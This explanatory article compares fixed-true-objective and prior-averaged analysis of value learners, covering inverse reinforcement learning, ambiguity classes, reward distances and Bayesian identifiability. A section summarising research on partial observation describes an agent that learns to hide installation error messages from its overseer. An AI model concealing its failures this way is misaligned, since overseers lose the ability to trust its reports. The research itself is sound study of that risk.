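# Priors over unknown objectives versus a fixed true objective in the analysis of value learning

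## What is a value learner, and what are the two ways of judging one?

A value learner is a system that infers what a person wants, usually from what the person does, and acts on what it infers. A modest example is a kitchen robot that works out which dish a cook is making from the cook's first few movements. Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a much more ambitious example, an AI system that learns an explicit utility function from human behaviour and maximises it, with the aim of making the world better for people than they could make it themselves. Much of the technical work is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, tries to extract the reward function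 from observed behaviour.

A value learner is hard to judge because how well it serves a person depends on what the person wants, which the learner does not know. In conditional analysis, the analyst fixes one objective as the true one and works out how well the learner does against it. In prior-averaged analysis, the analyst assigns a probability to each of many possible objectives and computes the learner's average performance across them. Both methods are standard, and they can rank the same two learners in opposite orders.

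### The terms, and a small example

An objective is a numerical description of what the person wants. It can be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a task, where the person wants a high total. The true objective is the one the analyst assumes the person has, and the candidate objectives are those the learner or the analyst considers possible.

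People contradict themselves, and no single utility function fits everything they do, which is a reason to doubt that a true objective exists. In the discussion below his essay, Shah answers that one could in principle rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and call a utility function "true" if it makes that sequence optimal. A commenter replied that the ranking would require hard judgement calls, each open to error, so this definition is as obscure as the term it defines. The doubt seems fair, but it gives no reason to prefer one way of judging a value learner over the other. Averaging over a prior also relies on the idea of a true objective, because the prior assigns each candidate a probability of being the true one.

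Suppose an assistant books journeys for someone who wants either the cheapest trip (objective U1) or the quickest (objective U2). It can book the cheap trip (a1), book the quick trip (a2), book a compromise between them, or ask which the person wants and then book it, which adds a short delay. The table gives the payoffs, along with some quantities that need explaining.

| Action | Payoff under U1 | Payoff under U2 | Regret if U1 is true | Regret if U2 is true | Bayesian regret, with probability p on U1 | Worst-case regret |
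|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − p) | 10 |
| a2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10p | 10 |
| hedge | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ask first | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its regret is how much less value it achieves, measured by the true objective, than the best policy for that objective. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define regret as the highest expected payoff that any feasible rule could earn in the true state of the world, minus the expected payoff of the rule under study. If the traveller wants the cheap trip, hedging earns 6 and the best policy earns 10, so hedging has a regret of 4. Bayesian regret is the average regret over the candidate objectives, weighted by a prior. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over those candidates and doesn't require a prior.

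If U1 is the true objective, a1 is the best action and asking earns 1 less. An analyst who considers only this case will conclude that the assistant should not have asked the traveller. If U1 instead has probability p, a1 earns 10p on average, a2 earns 10(1 − p), hedging earns 6 and asking earns 9. Asking always beats hedging, because it earns more under either objective. It beats a1 when 10p is less than 9, and a2 when 10(1 − p) is less than 9, so it is the best action when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

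The disagreement comes from whether the analyst averages over the possible objectives, not from the use of regret in place of payoff. Lim and Park point out that minimising Bayesian regret is equivalent to maximising expected payoff, since the payoff of the best possible rule does not depend on which rule the learner follows. In the example, the best possible payoff is 10 under both objectives, so Bayesian regret is 10 minus the expected payoff.

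Averaging over a prior also lets the analyst separate the regret due to not knowing the objective from the regret due to the learner's choice of policy. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on agents in unknown environments, splits a policy's Bayesian regret into the regret of the best policy available to someone who has only the prior, plus whatever the policy loses relative to that one. At p = 0.5 the best such policy is to ask, which has a regret of 1. The hedge has a regret of 4, of which 1 comes from not knowing the objective and 3 from choosing a worse policy than asking. The analyst who has fixed U1 also assigns asking a regret of 1, but cannot tell that the loss was unavoidable for an assistant that had only the prior.

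So far we have treated p as fixed, but a real value learner updates it on evidence. The prior is the set of probabilities before the evidence, and the posterior is the set afterwards. To update, the learner needs a behaviour model, a rule that links a person's objective to the choices the learner sees. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every algorithm of this kind needs such a model, and that the true relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex.

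Suppose that in the assistant's behaviour model, a traveller who wants cheap trips takes the night coach 90% of the time, and one who wants quick trips takes it 30% of the time. Each coach trip in the traveller's records triples the odds on U1. Starting from p = 0.5, one coach trip raises the posterior to 0.75, and the assistant should still ask. Two raise it to exactly 0.9, where asking and a1 are equally good. After three, the posterior is about 0.96 and a1 has an expected payoff of about 9.6, so asking is no longer worth the delay. If both kinds of traveller took the coach equally often, coach trips would not change the odds, which is the simplest case of what researchers call ambiguity.

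### What the learner knows and what the analyst assumes

How a value learner chooses its actions and how an analyst scores it are separate questions that are easily confused. The learner may take its uncertainty about the objective into account when it acts, or it may act as if a single objective were certainly right. The analyst may average the score over possible objectives or hold one fixed. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* observes that an agent ignorant of its environment has to measure regret under a prior. This constraint applies to the agent but not to the analyst, who stands outside the problem and can choose any objective to treat as the true one.

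Textbook presentations can blur this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, has a table that pairs knowledge of a prior with maximising the average, and the absence of a prior with minimising regret in the true environment. Both pairings are natural, but neither is necessary. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a counterexample from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A Bayesian learner can start from a sufficiently uninformative prior and still perform well when judged without a prior. Showing this requires a different proof, because the usual one assumes that the learner has the true prior.

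Learner and analyst can therefore combine in four ways, and the literature has examples of each.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies assistance games (also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a human knows the goal and a robot has to infer it while helping. The robot, which is the learner, updates a posterior over goals each time the human acts. The analyst scores the outcome by expected return, averaged over goals drawn from a prior that both players know. The learner's prior and the analyst's prior are the same here, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that there are two.

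The same paper then keeps the learner uncertain but fixes the true objective. A human and a robot build one of two block shapes. At a certain point the true shape calls for a block at the side, while the rival shape can take the next block either at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the human chooses moves as if working alone and hardly ever errs. If the human places a block at the side, the robot treats that move as certain under the true shape and as having a probability of one half under the rival. By Bayes' rule, a prior of b on the true shape becomes a posterior of 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.25 the posterior is 0.4, so the robot still favours the rival and finishes the wrong structure. It would also have done so if the human had placed the block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that whenever b is below one third, the human has no move that prevents the error. An analyst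 who averaged over the robot's own prior would weight this failure by less than one third and might well accept it, whereas one who fixed the true objective would see that a person with that goal cannot get the robot to help.

An analyst can also average over possible rewards when judging a learner that has no uncertainty about its own. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019) used a task in which simulated vehicles drive to a goal past nine zones, one of which carries a penalty of 10. They gave the nine possible reward functions equal probability and trained a policy on their average, in which every zone carries a penalty of about 1.1. The policy treats this average as its only reward, and its score is its average return over the nine reward functions. Averaging the rewards before training is legitimate because the policy learns nothing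 about the true reward while it drives.

The remaining case is a learner that returns one policy and faces one fixed true objective. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) treat an expert, such as a driver, as maximising a reward function built from known features, and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a policy that performs close to the expert's. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but they still measure the policy's performance by it, because the analyst can reason about that function without knowing what it is.

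In the booking example, the assistant's regret depends both on how it handles uncertainty and on how the analysis judges it. Let p be 0.6. An assistant that settles on the more likely objective plays a1, and one that stays uncertain asks. If U1 is fixed as the truth, settling has a regret of 0 and asking has a regret of 1. Averaged over the prior, settling has a regret of 4 and asking has a regret of 1. A reader who knows only that "the assistant was uncertain" or only that "the analysis used a prior" cannot tell which comparison is being made.

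### The learner that always guesses the same thing

A flaw in conditional analysis is that it can favour an assistant that learns nothing. Suppose an assistant always plays a1, without looking at records or asking questions. It would book the cheap trip even for a traveller who had asked for the quick one. If the analyst considers only the case where U1 is true, this assistant has zero regret and beats the assistant that asks, because its built-in guess happens to match the analyst's assumption.

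The same error can occur in practice when an experimenter tests a value learner in a simulator with one hand-written reward function as the truth. A learner with a built-in bias towards rewards of that sort will score well for reasons unrelated to learning, and the experimenter can't detect this from the test.

An analyst who considers only U1 also uses a prior, one that gives U1 probability 1. Setting p = 1 in the table makes the Bayesian regret column identical to the column for regret under U1.

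The remedy is to analyse the learner with the true objective held fixed, and to require a guarantee that holds for every objective that might have been true. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In their model, nature fixes a sequence of preferences before play begins, one for each round. The human sees each preference in turn, while the assistant sees only the human's action and the reward that follows. They compare the pair's total reward with a fixed fraction, about 63%, of what the best joint policy could have earned in hindsight, and prove that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The result uses no prior and holds for any sequence nature might have chosen. An assistant that always played a1 could not meet this standard, because its total shortfall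 with a traveller who wanted the quick trip in every round would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Checking every possible true objective shows that the constant guesser can do badly, but not that it is worse than a learner that asks. Each learner has a list of regrets, one for each possible truth: (0, 10) for the assistant that always plays a1, (1, 1) for the one that asks, and (4, 4) for the one that hedges. Asking does better than hedging under both objectives, so the analyst can rule out hedging. Asking and always playing a1 are each better under one objective, so the lists alone don't rank them. Statisticians call a rule admissible when no other rule does at least as well under every truth and strictly better under some, and always playing a1 is admissible in this sense. To rank it below asking, the analyst has to add a criterion, such as a prior with p below 0.9 or a comparison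 of worst-case regrets, which are 10 for always playing a1 and 1 for asking.

### Where the two conventions come from

Two papers from 2000 state the two conventions clearly. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) criticised traditional decision theory for ignoring uncertainty about a user's utilities, and proposed treating a utility as a random variable like any other. They worked on prenatal testing, where the choice of test, the health of the fetus, the risk of miscarriage and the prospects of a later pregnancy combine into 108 outcomes, or 66 after simplification. Interviewers could get through only about ten outcomes an hour, and patients' answers grew less consistent as they tired. Chajewska and Koller therefore learned a probability distribution from a database of earlier patients' utilities, with a separate component for each subpopulation of like-minded patients.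 Starting from this distribution, the next patient would have far fewer questions to answer.

The prior has an unusually concrete meaning in this setting because it describes how utilities vary across a population. An average taken over it estimates how well the method will serve future patients. When a system serves one person whose objective does not vary, a prior can only express someone's degree of belief, and it is less clear why the person being served should care about the average.

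Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took behaviour that was already optimal and looked for a single reward function behind it. They found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that picks a reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) brought the probabilistic convention into inverse reinforcement learning, combining prior knowledge with the expert's actions to obtain a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one.

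## How can ambiguity be measured without a prior?

Neither Ng and Russell's heuristic nor Ramachandran and Amir's distribution measures how much the reward functions that explain the same behaviour differ in ways that matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to assess this without picking or weighting any of the rewards. Skalse and Abate later added a distance between rewards to quantify these differences.

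### Ambiguity classes and what an application tolerates

The framework starts from a true reward function R*, which the learner observes only through f(R*), where f is a rule that turns a reward function into data. For example, f could return the policy of a person who acts on that reward, or the person's ranking of every pair of possible journeys. With unlimited data, a sensible learner ends up with a reward function R_H that fits the data, meaning f(R_H) = f(R*). All the reward functions that produce the same data under f form an ambiguity class, and the learner cannot use more data of the same kind to work out which member of the class is R*.

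Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the learnt reward will be used. Let g be what someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. Then g tolerates the ambiguity of f if f(R1) = f(R2) always implies g(R1) = g(R2). For example, if travellers who want cheap trips and travellers who want quick trips take the night coach equally often, data on coach trips alone leave the two objectives in the same ambiguity class. This is a problem for an assistant that has to book the best trip, because the best trip differs between the two objectives. If the assistant only has to decide whether to send a reminder before departure, and both kinds of traveller want one, the ambiguity does not affect its decision.

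These definitions don't use a probability distribution over reward functions. The rule f may involve probabilities, since people can choose at random and trains can be late, but the analyst never has to decide how likely R1 is compared with R2. Tolerance is a condition on every pair of rewards, so if it holds, it holds whichever reward is true. This is conditional analysis repeated for every possible R*. The framework also rules out the assistant that always guesses U1, because if U2 is true and produces different data from U1, then U1 does not fit the data and the learner cannot return it.

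The condition is strict, because a single pair of rewards, however implausible, is enough to violate it. The next section discusses whether a prior over rewards would weaken this conclusion.

The same definitions let an analyst compare sources of data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if each of its classes fits inside a class of the other. Processing data therefore never removes ambiguity, because two rewards that give the same data also give the same value for anything computed from it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources distinguishes some rewards that the other can't, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. They add that most sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways within one environment, so watching a person in several environments may help more than collecting several kinds of data in one.

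### Potential shaping: different rewards, same best journey

Much of the ambiguity in reward learning comes from a transformation called potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let s be the current state, a the action and s' the next state. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward by

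R2(s, a, s') = R1(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Suppose a traveller at home can take a coach straight to the destination, or go to the station and take a train. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be zero at home and at the destination. The table shows an original reward R1 and two shaped versions of it, R2 with Φ(station) = 10 and R3 with Φ(station) = −1,000.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach from home to destination | 6 | 6 | 6 |
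| Home to station | 0 | 9 | −900 |
| Train from station to destination | 10 | 0 | 1,010 |
| Total by coach | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Discounted total by train | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 | −900 + 0.9 × 1,010 = 9 |

The three rewards seem to describe very different travellers. The first wants to arrive by train, the second enjoys getting to the station, and the third dreads the station and is greatly relieved to leave it. All three should take the train, and each prefers it to the coach by exactly 3.

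This would happen with any numbers, because the amount γΦ(s') added on entering a state cancels the amount Φ(s') subtracted on leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by one more factor of γ. Over a whole journey only −Φ(start) remains, so the total for every journey from the same starting point changes by the same amount and the ranking of the journeys stays the same.

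Two other changes are harmless. The first multiplies the whole reward by a positive number. The second, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward fixed. If a taxi is on time half the time, a reward of 10 for being on time and 0 for being late has the same average as the reverse. As long as the probability stays at one half, both give the traveller the same reason to take the taxi.

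Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition, since two rewards that meet it can still rank the other policies differently.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To measure the size of an ambiguity class, the analyst needs a distance between rewards. Writing each reward as a list of numbers and taking the straight-line distance works badly. R1 and R3 in the table are more than 1,300 apart, although they order all policies identically. A very small reward is also close to its negative, even though the two order all policies in opposite ways.

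Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). To remove irrelevant differences, the standard version first replaces each reward with the smallest reward (in straight-line length) that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. It then divides each result by its length, unless that length is zero, to remove differences of scale. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two resulting rewards. It ranges from 0, when the two rewards order all policies in the same way, to 1, when they order them in exactly opposite ways.

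The steps are easy to follow when the traveller faces the same single choice each time. Suppose one traveller values the train at 10, the coach at 9 and a flight at 0, while another values them at 10, 0 and 9. With only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to every option, so the first step just subtracts the average. The first reward becomes (3.67, 2.67, −6.33) and the second becomes (3.67, −6.33, 2.67). Both have length 7.79. Dividing each by its length and halving the distance between the results gives about 0.82 out of a maximum of 1, even though the two travellers agree on the best option.

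What makes this distance useful is its connection to regret. Write J1(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π measured by R1, and J2(π) for the same thing measured by R2. Suppose someone replaces π1 with π2 because π2 does at least as well by R2. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss measured by R1 satisfies

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U × (max J1 − min J1) × d(R1, R2),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that does not depend on the two rewards. They also prove a bound in the other direction: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so the choice is less arbitrary than it looks. Skalse and Abate call the loss a worst-case regret, but here the worst case is over policies,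 with the two rewards held fixed.

The diameter of an ambiguity class is the largest distance between two of its members (strictly, the supremum of these distances). Different true rewards can fall into classes with different diameters, so two measures summarize the ambiguity, and both can be computed without a prior. The upper diameter is the largest diameter of any class and describes the worst case, where the data leave the most ambiguity about the true reward. The lower diameter is the smallest and describes the best case.

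### What behaviour reveals in a fixed environment

The size of the ambiguity depends heavily on the behaviour model. Inverse reinforcement learning mostly uses three. In the first and simplest, the person always acts optimally. In the second, the person is Boltzmann-rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β controls how reliably the person picks the better action. In the third, known as maximum causal entropy, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

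People who make mistakes are easier to learn from. If the two travellers above act optimally, both always take the train, and the learner cannot tell them apart. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.2, both take the train about 51% of the time, but the first takes the coach 42% of the time and the flight 7%, while the second takes the flight 42% of the time and the coach 7%. From these mistakes, the learner can infer which option each traveller ranks second and how close it is to the train.

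Under a Boltzmann-rational policy, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions in the same state equals β times the difference between their Q-values. A complete record of the policy therefore fixes all these differences. It leaves open only one constant per state, represented by Φ, and how reward is divided among outcomes when the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that these two freedoms, shaping and redistribution, are the only sources of ambiguity, and that the same is true for causal entropy. Since neither changes the order of policies, the upper and lower diameters are both zero. Whatever R* is, a learner with the right model and unlimited data recovers a reward that orders all policies correctly in that environment.

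For optimal behaviour the lower diameter is zero but the upper diameter is not, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate do not calculate the upper diameter, which depends on the environment, but they expect it to be quite large in most cases. The single-choice example supports this. With three options, the class of rewards for which the train alone is best has a diameter of about 0.87. With 21 options, a similar calculation gives about 0.98, almost the maximum. The lower diameter is zero because of special cases, such as when the data show that the traveller is equally happy with every option and nothing is left to learn.

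A large diameter need not matter if the assistant only needs an optimal policy. Both travellers like the train best, so it can book the train. But Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the other policies matters. An assistant that has learnt the first traveller's reward and picks the second-best option will book the coach, which is worth nothing to the second traveller.

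Even the guarantee about optimal policies requires the data to show every optimal action. Suppose the learner assumes that a traveller who is indifferent between coach and train always takes the coach. If it sees only coach trips, it may conclude that the two are equally good and book the train for someone who strictly prefers the coach. Skalse and Abate show that every version of the optimality model that can leave out some optimal actions is too ambiguous to identify the set of optimal policies.

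A person who ranks journeys without error reveals which they prefer, but not how much more they value one than another. Suppose two travellers both put a punctual flight first, the train second and a delayed flight last. One values them at 10, 6 and 0, and the other at 10, 2 and 0. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight is worth 5 on average to both, so the first should take the train and the second should fly. Because they rank the three identically, no number of error-free comparisons will tell the assistant whether to book the train or the flight. If the travellers instead choose with Boltzmann noise, the assistant can infer the size of the gaps in value from how often they make mistakes.

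These results assume idealised people. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on the exact form of the noise and on observing each comparison often enough to learn its probability. With a few dozen choices, the learner can only roughly estimate the frequencies and the gaps, and a diameter of zero does not indicate how fast it will improve. If real people err in some other way, the behaviour model is wrong and the result does not apply as it stands.

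### What happens when the environment changes

The guarantees for Boltzmann-rational behaviour hold only if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learnt it. For example, suppose the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89 for the travellers with rewards R1 and R3. Under R1, the train is now worth 0.89 × 10 = 8.9, which is still more than the coach. Under R3, it is worth −900 + 0.89 × 1,010 = −1.1, so the coach is better. Because the journey involves only one decision, the two rewards order the policies in opposite ways, and the distance between them rises from 0 to 1.

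A change in the transition dynamics, the probabilities of moving between states, has the same effect. Suppose a taxi is on time half the time, and the reward is 5 + k for arriving on time and 5 − k for arriving late. The average reward is 5 whatever k is, so the learner cannot tell one value of k from another. In another city, where taxis are on time 51% of the time, the average is 5 + 0.02k. This is 25 if k is 1,000 and −15 if k is −1,000, and other choices of k can make it as high or low as one likes.

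Skalse and Abate show that both examples are typical. If redistribution leaves the data unchanged, then the lower and upper diameters are both 1 after any change in the transition dynamics, even an arbitrarily small change that affects a single state. If shaping leaves the data unchanged, any change in the discount factor has the same result, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. Under all three standard behaviour models, both redistribution and shaping leave the data unchanged. Because the lower diameter is 1, the rewards that fit the data include, for every R*, pairs that are as far apart as possible in the new environment.

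The result concerns the whole ambiguity class, so it does not predict that every learner will fail after a small change. The rewards in the class that cause failure can be as extreme as R3, which attaches a penalty of 900 to reaching a station, and a learner with an inductive bias against such rewards might never return one. But the result shows that any confidence in the new environment has to come from that bias, since the data fit the extreme rewards as well as the others.

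The result for transition dynamics also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. If the reward can depend only on the current state and the action, it cannot be redistributed across outcomes, as Skalse and colleagues note, and the taxi example no longer applies. But excluding rewards that depend on outcomes is a substantial assumption, since a traveller who takes a taxi usually cares whether it arrives on time.

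### When the person sees only part of what happened

So far the person has known what they were choosing or judging. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of a system's behaviours, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. If the person sees everything and chooses with Boltzmann noise, how often they pick one episode over another determines the difference between the episodes' returns, or total rewards. The learner can then reconstruct every return up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

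*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who sees only part of each episode, such as a log file. For each log, the person has a belief that assigns a probability to every episode that could have produced it, and compares logs by their expected returns under these beliefs. Let G be the list of true returns, one for each possible episode, and let B be the table of beliefs, with one row for each possible log. Then the product BG lists the return the person expects from each log.

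Now suppose that the learner knows B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can work out BG up to a constant. If BG' = 0, it cannot detect whether G' has been added to G, because the addition does not change how any log looks. A return function therefore fits the feedback if and only if it has the form G + G' + c, where c is a constant, BG' = 0, and some reward function could produce G' by adding up rewards over the steps of an episode. The possible lists G' form a linear subspace, so if any of them is nonzero, its multiples are also undetectable and can be arbitrarily large.

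The probabilities in B describe what the person thinks happened. They are not a prior over what the person wants, and the result holds for every true G.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can lead to harm. An agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can run the second installation normally or with a command that hides error messages. The person values a successful installation at 10, a visible failure at −5, and a hidden failure at −5 − r, where r is the penalty for hiding it. A successful installation produces the same log with either command.

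Suppose a person who sees this log thinks the two commands are equally likely. The feedback then determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, which is 10. A reward of 110 for success with the hiding command and −90 for success without it has the same average, so it fits the feedback perfectly. If half of all installations fail and the penalty r is 20, the best policy under this reward is to hide errors. Under the true reward, that policy has a regret of 10, half the penalty. A larger penalty raises the regret in proportion, and hiding errors can still be made to look best by moving the two values further apart. Lang and colleagues prove that the return functions that fit the feedback can allow arbitrarily high regret.

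This ambiguity is different from the kind that potential shaping creates. Under the usual technical assumptions, shaping changes all returns by the same constant, so the learner loses no information it needs. In the CUDA example, the learner lacks information about what the person wants.

Whether partial observation has this effect depends on what the learner can infer from the rest of the feedback. In a second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. A quiet successful installation of NumPy leaves the same log as not trying, but the learner can resolve the ambiguity. It gets the value of stopping after Python from other logs, which the person can interpret with certainty. From that value and the average value of the ambiguous log, it can work out the value of a quiet success.

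Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, using two settings for each. A learner that wrongly assumed the person saw everything never found the optimal policy. A learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. It failed in one CUDA setting and succeeded in the other, although the theory predicts remaining ambiguity in both. Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The experiment is tiny, but it illustrates that a learner can succeed in one run by picking a harmless member of an ambiguity class that may still contain dangerous ones. In a further example, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ignoring the person's limited view would.

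Knowing B is a demanding assumption, because the table needs an entry for every combination of a log and a full episode, and people do not form beliefs about complex software in this way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole episodes with beliefs about features, meaning the properties a person cares about. Each episode has a true strength for each feature, and its return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the person values that feature. The person's evaluation uses the same weights but applies them to the strengths the person believes are present.

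Suppose a person judges computer programs by tidiness, which they value at 1, and correctness, which they value at 5. If they believe that every program they are shown is as correct as it is tidy, a learner can infer from their evaluations only that the two values add up to 6. Values of 5 for tidiness and 1 for correctness would fit equally well, but would lead the learner to favour tidy programs that do not work. Showing the person one program they believe is tidy but wrong would resolve the ambiguity, because their evaluation of it would give the value of tidiness alone.

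Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about the returns. This holds, in particular, when the features that the person believes are present, across all observations, linearly span the combinations that can occur in the environment. If tidiness and correctness always went together in reality too, the learner would not need to learn their values separately. The analyst may also exclude some values in advance, such as those that break a known symmetry of the environment. This reduces the set of candidates without assigning probabilities to those that remain.

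Nobody has a full list of the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the learner know the exact belief model. The learner can use another model if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because researchers have already found linear maps from these representations to features people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and they leave experiments to future work.

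## Would adding a prior change the verdict on ambiguity?

A single implausible pair of rewards is enough to make a source of data too ambiguous for a task. A prior can give implausible rewards very little weight, which changes how well a learner can expect to do. But it can't help the learner tell apart two rewards in the same ambiguity class or restore a guarantee that covers every possible true reward.

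### What evidence does to a prior

Let D be the evidence, and let R1 and R2 be two candidate rewards. Bayes' rule gives P(R1 | D) = P(D | R1) × P(R1) / P(D), and likewise for R2. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(D):

P(R1 | D) / P(R2 | D) = [P(D | R1) / P(D | R2)] × [P(R1) / P(R2)].

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence D under R1 divided by its probability under R2. If R1 and R2 are in the same ambiguity class, these two probabilities are equal for every possible D. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds regardless of the number of observations.

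The probability of each reward can still change. Suppose a traveller wants cheap, quick or scenic trips, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Wanting cheap trips and wanting quick trips lead to the same pattern of coach trips, and the traveller's records are 100 times more probable under that pattern than under the one for scenic trips. The posterior probabilities are about 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. Cheap and quick have both become more probable, but cheap is still exactly three times as probable as quick.

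*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) splits the prior into a distribution over what the data can identify, which here is the ambiguity class, and a distribution over the candidates within each class. Since the evidence depends only on the class, it updates the first distribution and leaves the second unchanged.

### When the prior washes out

Suppose one assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a traveller wants cheap trips, and another starts with odds of 9 to 1 against. If travellers who want cheap trips take the night coach 90% of the time and others take it 30% of the time, as before, each coach trip triples the odds that the traveller wants cheap trips, and each trip by other means divides them by seven. After 18 coach trips out of 20, both assistants are more than 99.999% sure that the traveller wants cheap trips. If both kinds of traveller took the coach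 equally often, the assistants would disagree as much after 20 trips as they did at the start.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the standard result on priors washing out when the unknown is a set of continuous quantities, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width proportional to 1/√n. The prior has no effect on this limit. In its usual form, the theorem requires:

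- a fixed, finite number of unknown quantities
- independent observations from a process that the model describes correctly
- probabilities that vary smoothly with the unknown quantities
- a prior density that is continuous and positive around the true values
- tests that can distinguish the true values from more distant ones with an error that shrinks to zero
- a nonsingular Fisher information matrix, meaning that a small change to the unknown quantities in any direction changes the probabilities of the data.

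The last two conditions fail under ambiguity. In the earlier taxi example, k is the size of both the bonus for arriving on time and the penalty for arriving late. The traveller's behaviour doesn't depend on k, so the Fisher information about k is zero and no test can distinguish one value of k from another. If the prior on k is normal with a standard deviation of 10, and independent of the average reward, the posterior on k also has a standard deviation of 10, however many trips the learner sees.

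Statisticians and econometricians study this situation as partial identification, and they call an ambiguity class the identified set. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) notes that the posterior for a partially identified quantity typically keeps a fixed width instead of shrinking like 1/√n, and cites an example by Moon and Schorfheide in which it becomes uniform over an interval that never narrows. The learner can still work out which class is the right one. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) finds that the posterior concentrates around the true identified set, although the data can't distinguish between points within it. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves a similar result that allows for infinitely many unknown quantities, provided the identified set is clearly separated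 from the alternatives.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, besides the ambiguity from potential shaping, behaviour in a fixed environment does not determine the reward in situations the person never reaches. The prior has to settle the reward there too. If a traveller never goes near a port, for example, the assistant's beliefs about how much they value ferries come entirely from its prior.

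### A shrinking posterior can hide ambiguity

A Bayesian learner produces a distribution, and its width can look like a measure of ambiguity. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use it this way to study what language models have learnt to pursue. They compare pairs of texts, one from a model trained to be less toxic and one from the original model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, start from a Gaussian prior on the weights, and update it over five rounds of data. The volume of the posterior falls in every round, and they take this as direct evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous.

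The volume of the posterior can shrink while the ambiguity remains. Suppose that in every pair of texts, the difference in tidiness equals the difference in correctness. Then only the sum of the two features' weights affects which text the model predicts will be preferred. As data accumulate, the exact posterior narrows for the sum but stays as wide as the prior for the difference between the weights. Its volume depends on the product of these two widths, so it shrinks towards zero even though the learner still can't tell which feature matters.

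The approximation that Bou and colleagues use could hide this further, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose each of two weights has a prior variance of 1, and the data add 99 to each weight's precision (the inverse of its variance) when the other is held fixed. If the exact posterior is Gaussian, the variance of the difference between the weights stays at 2, but the best approximation with independent weights gives a variance of 0.02.

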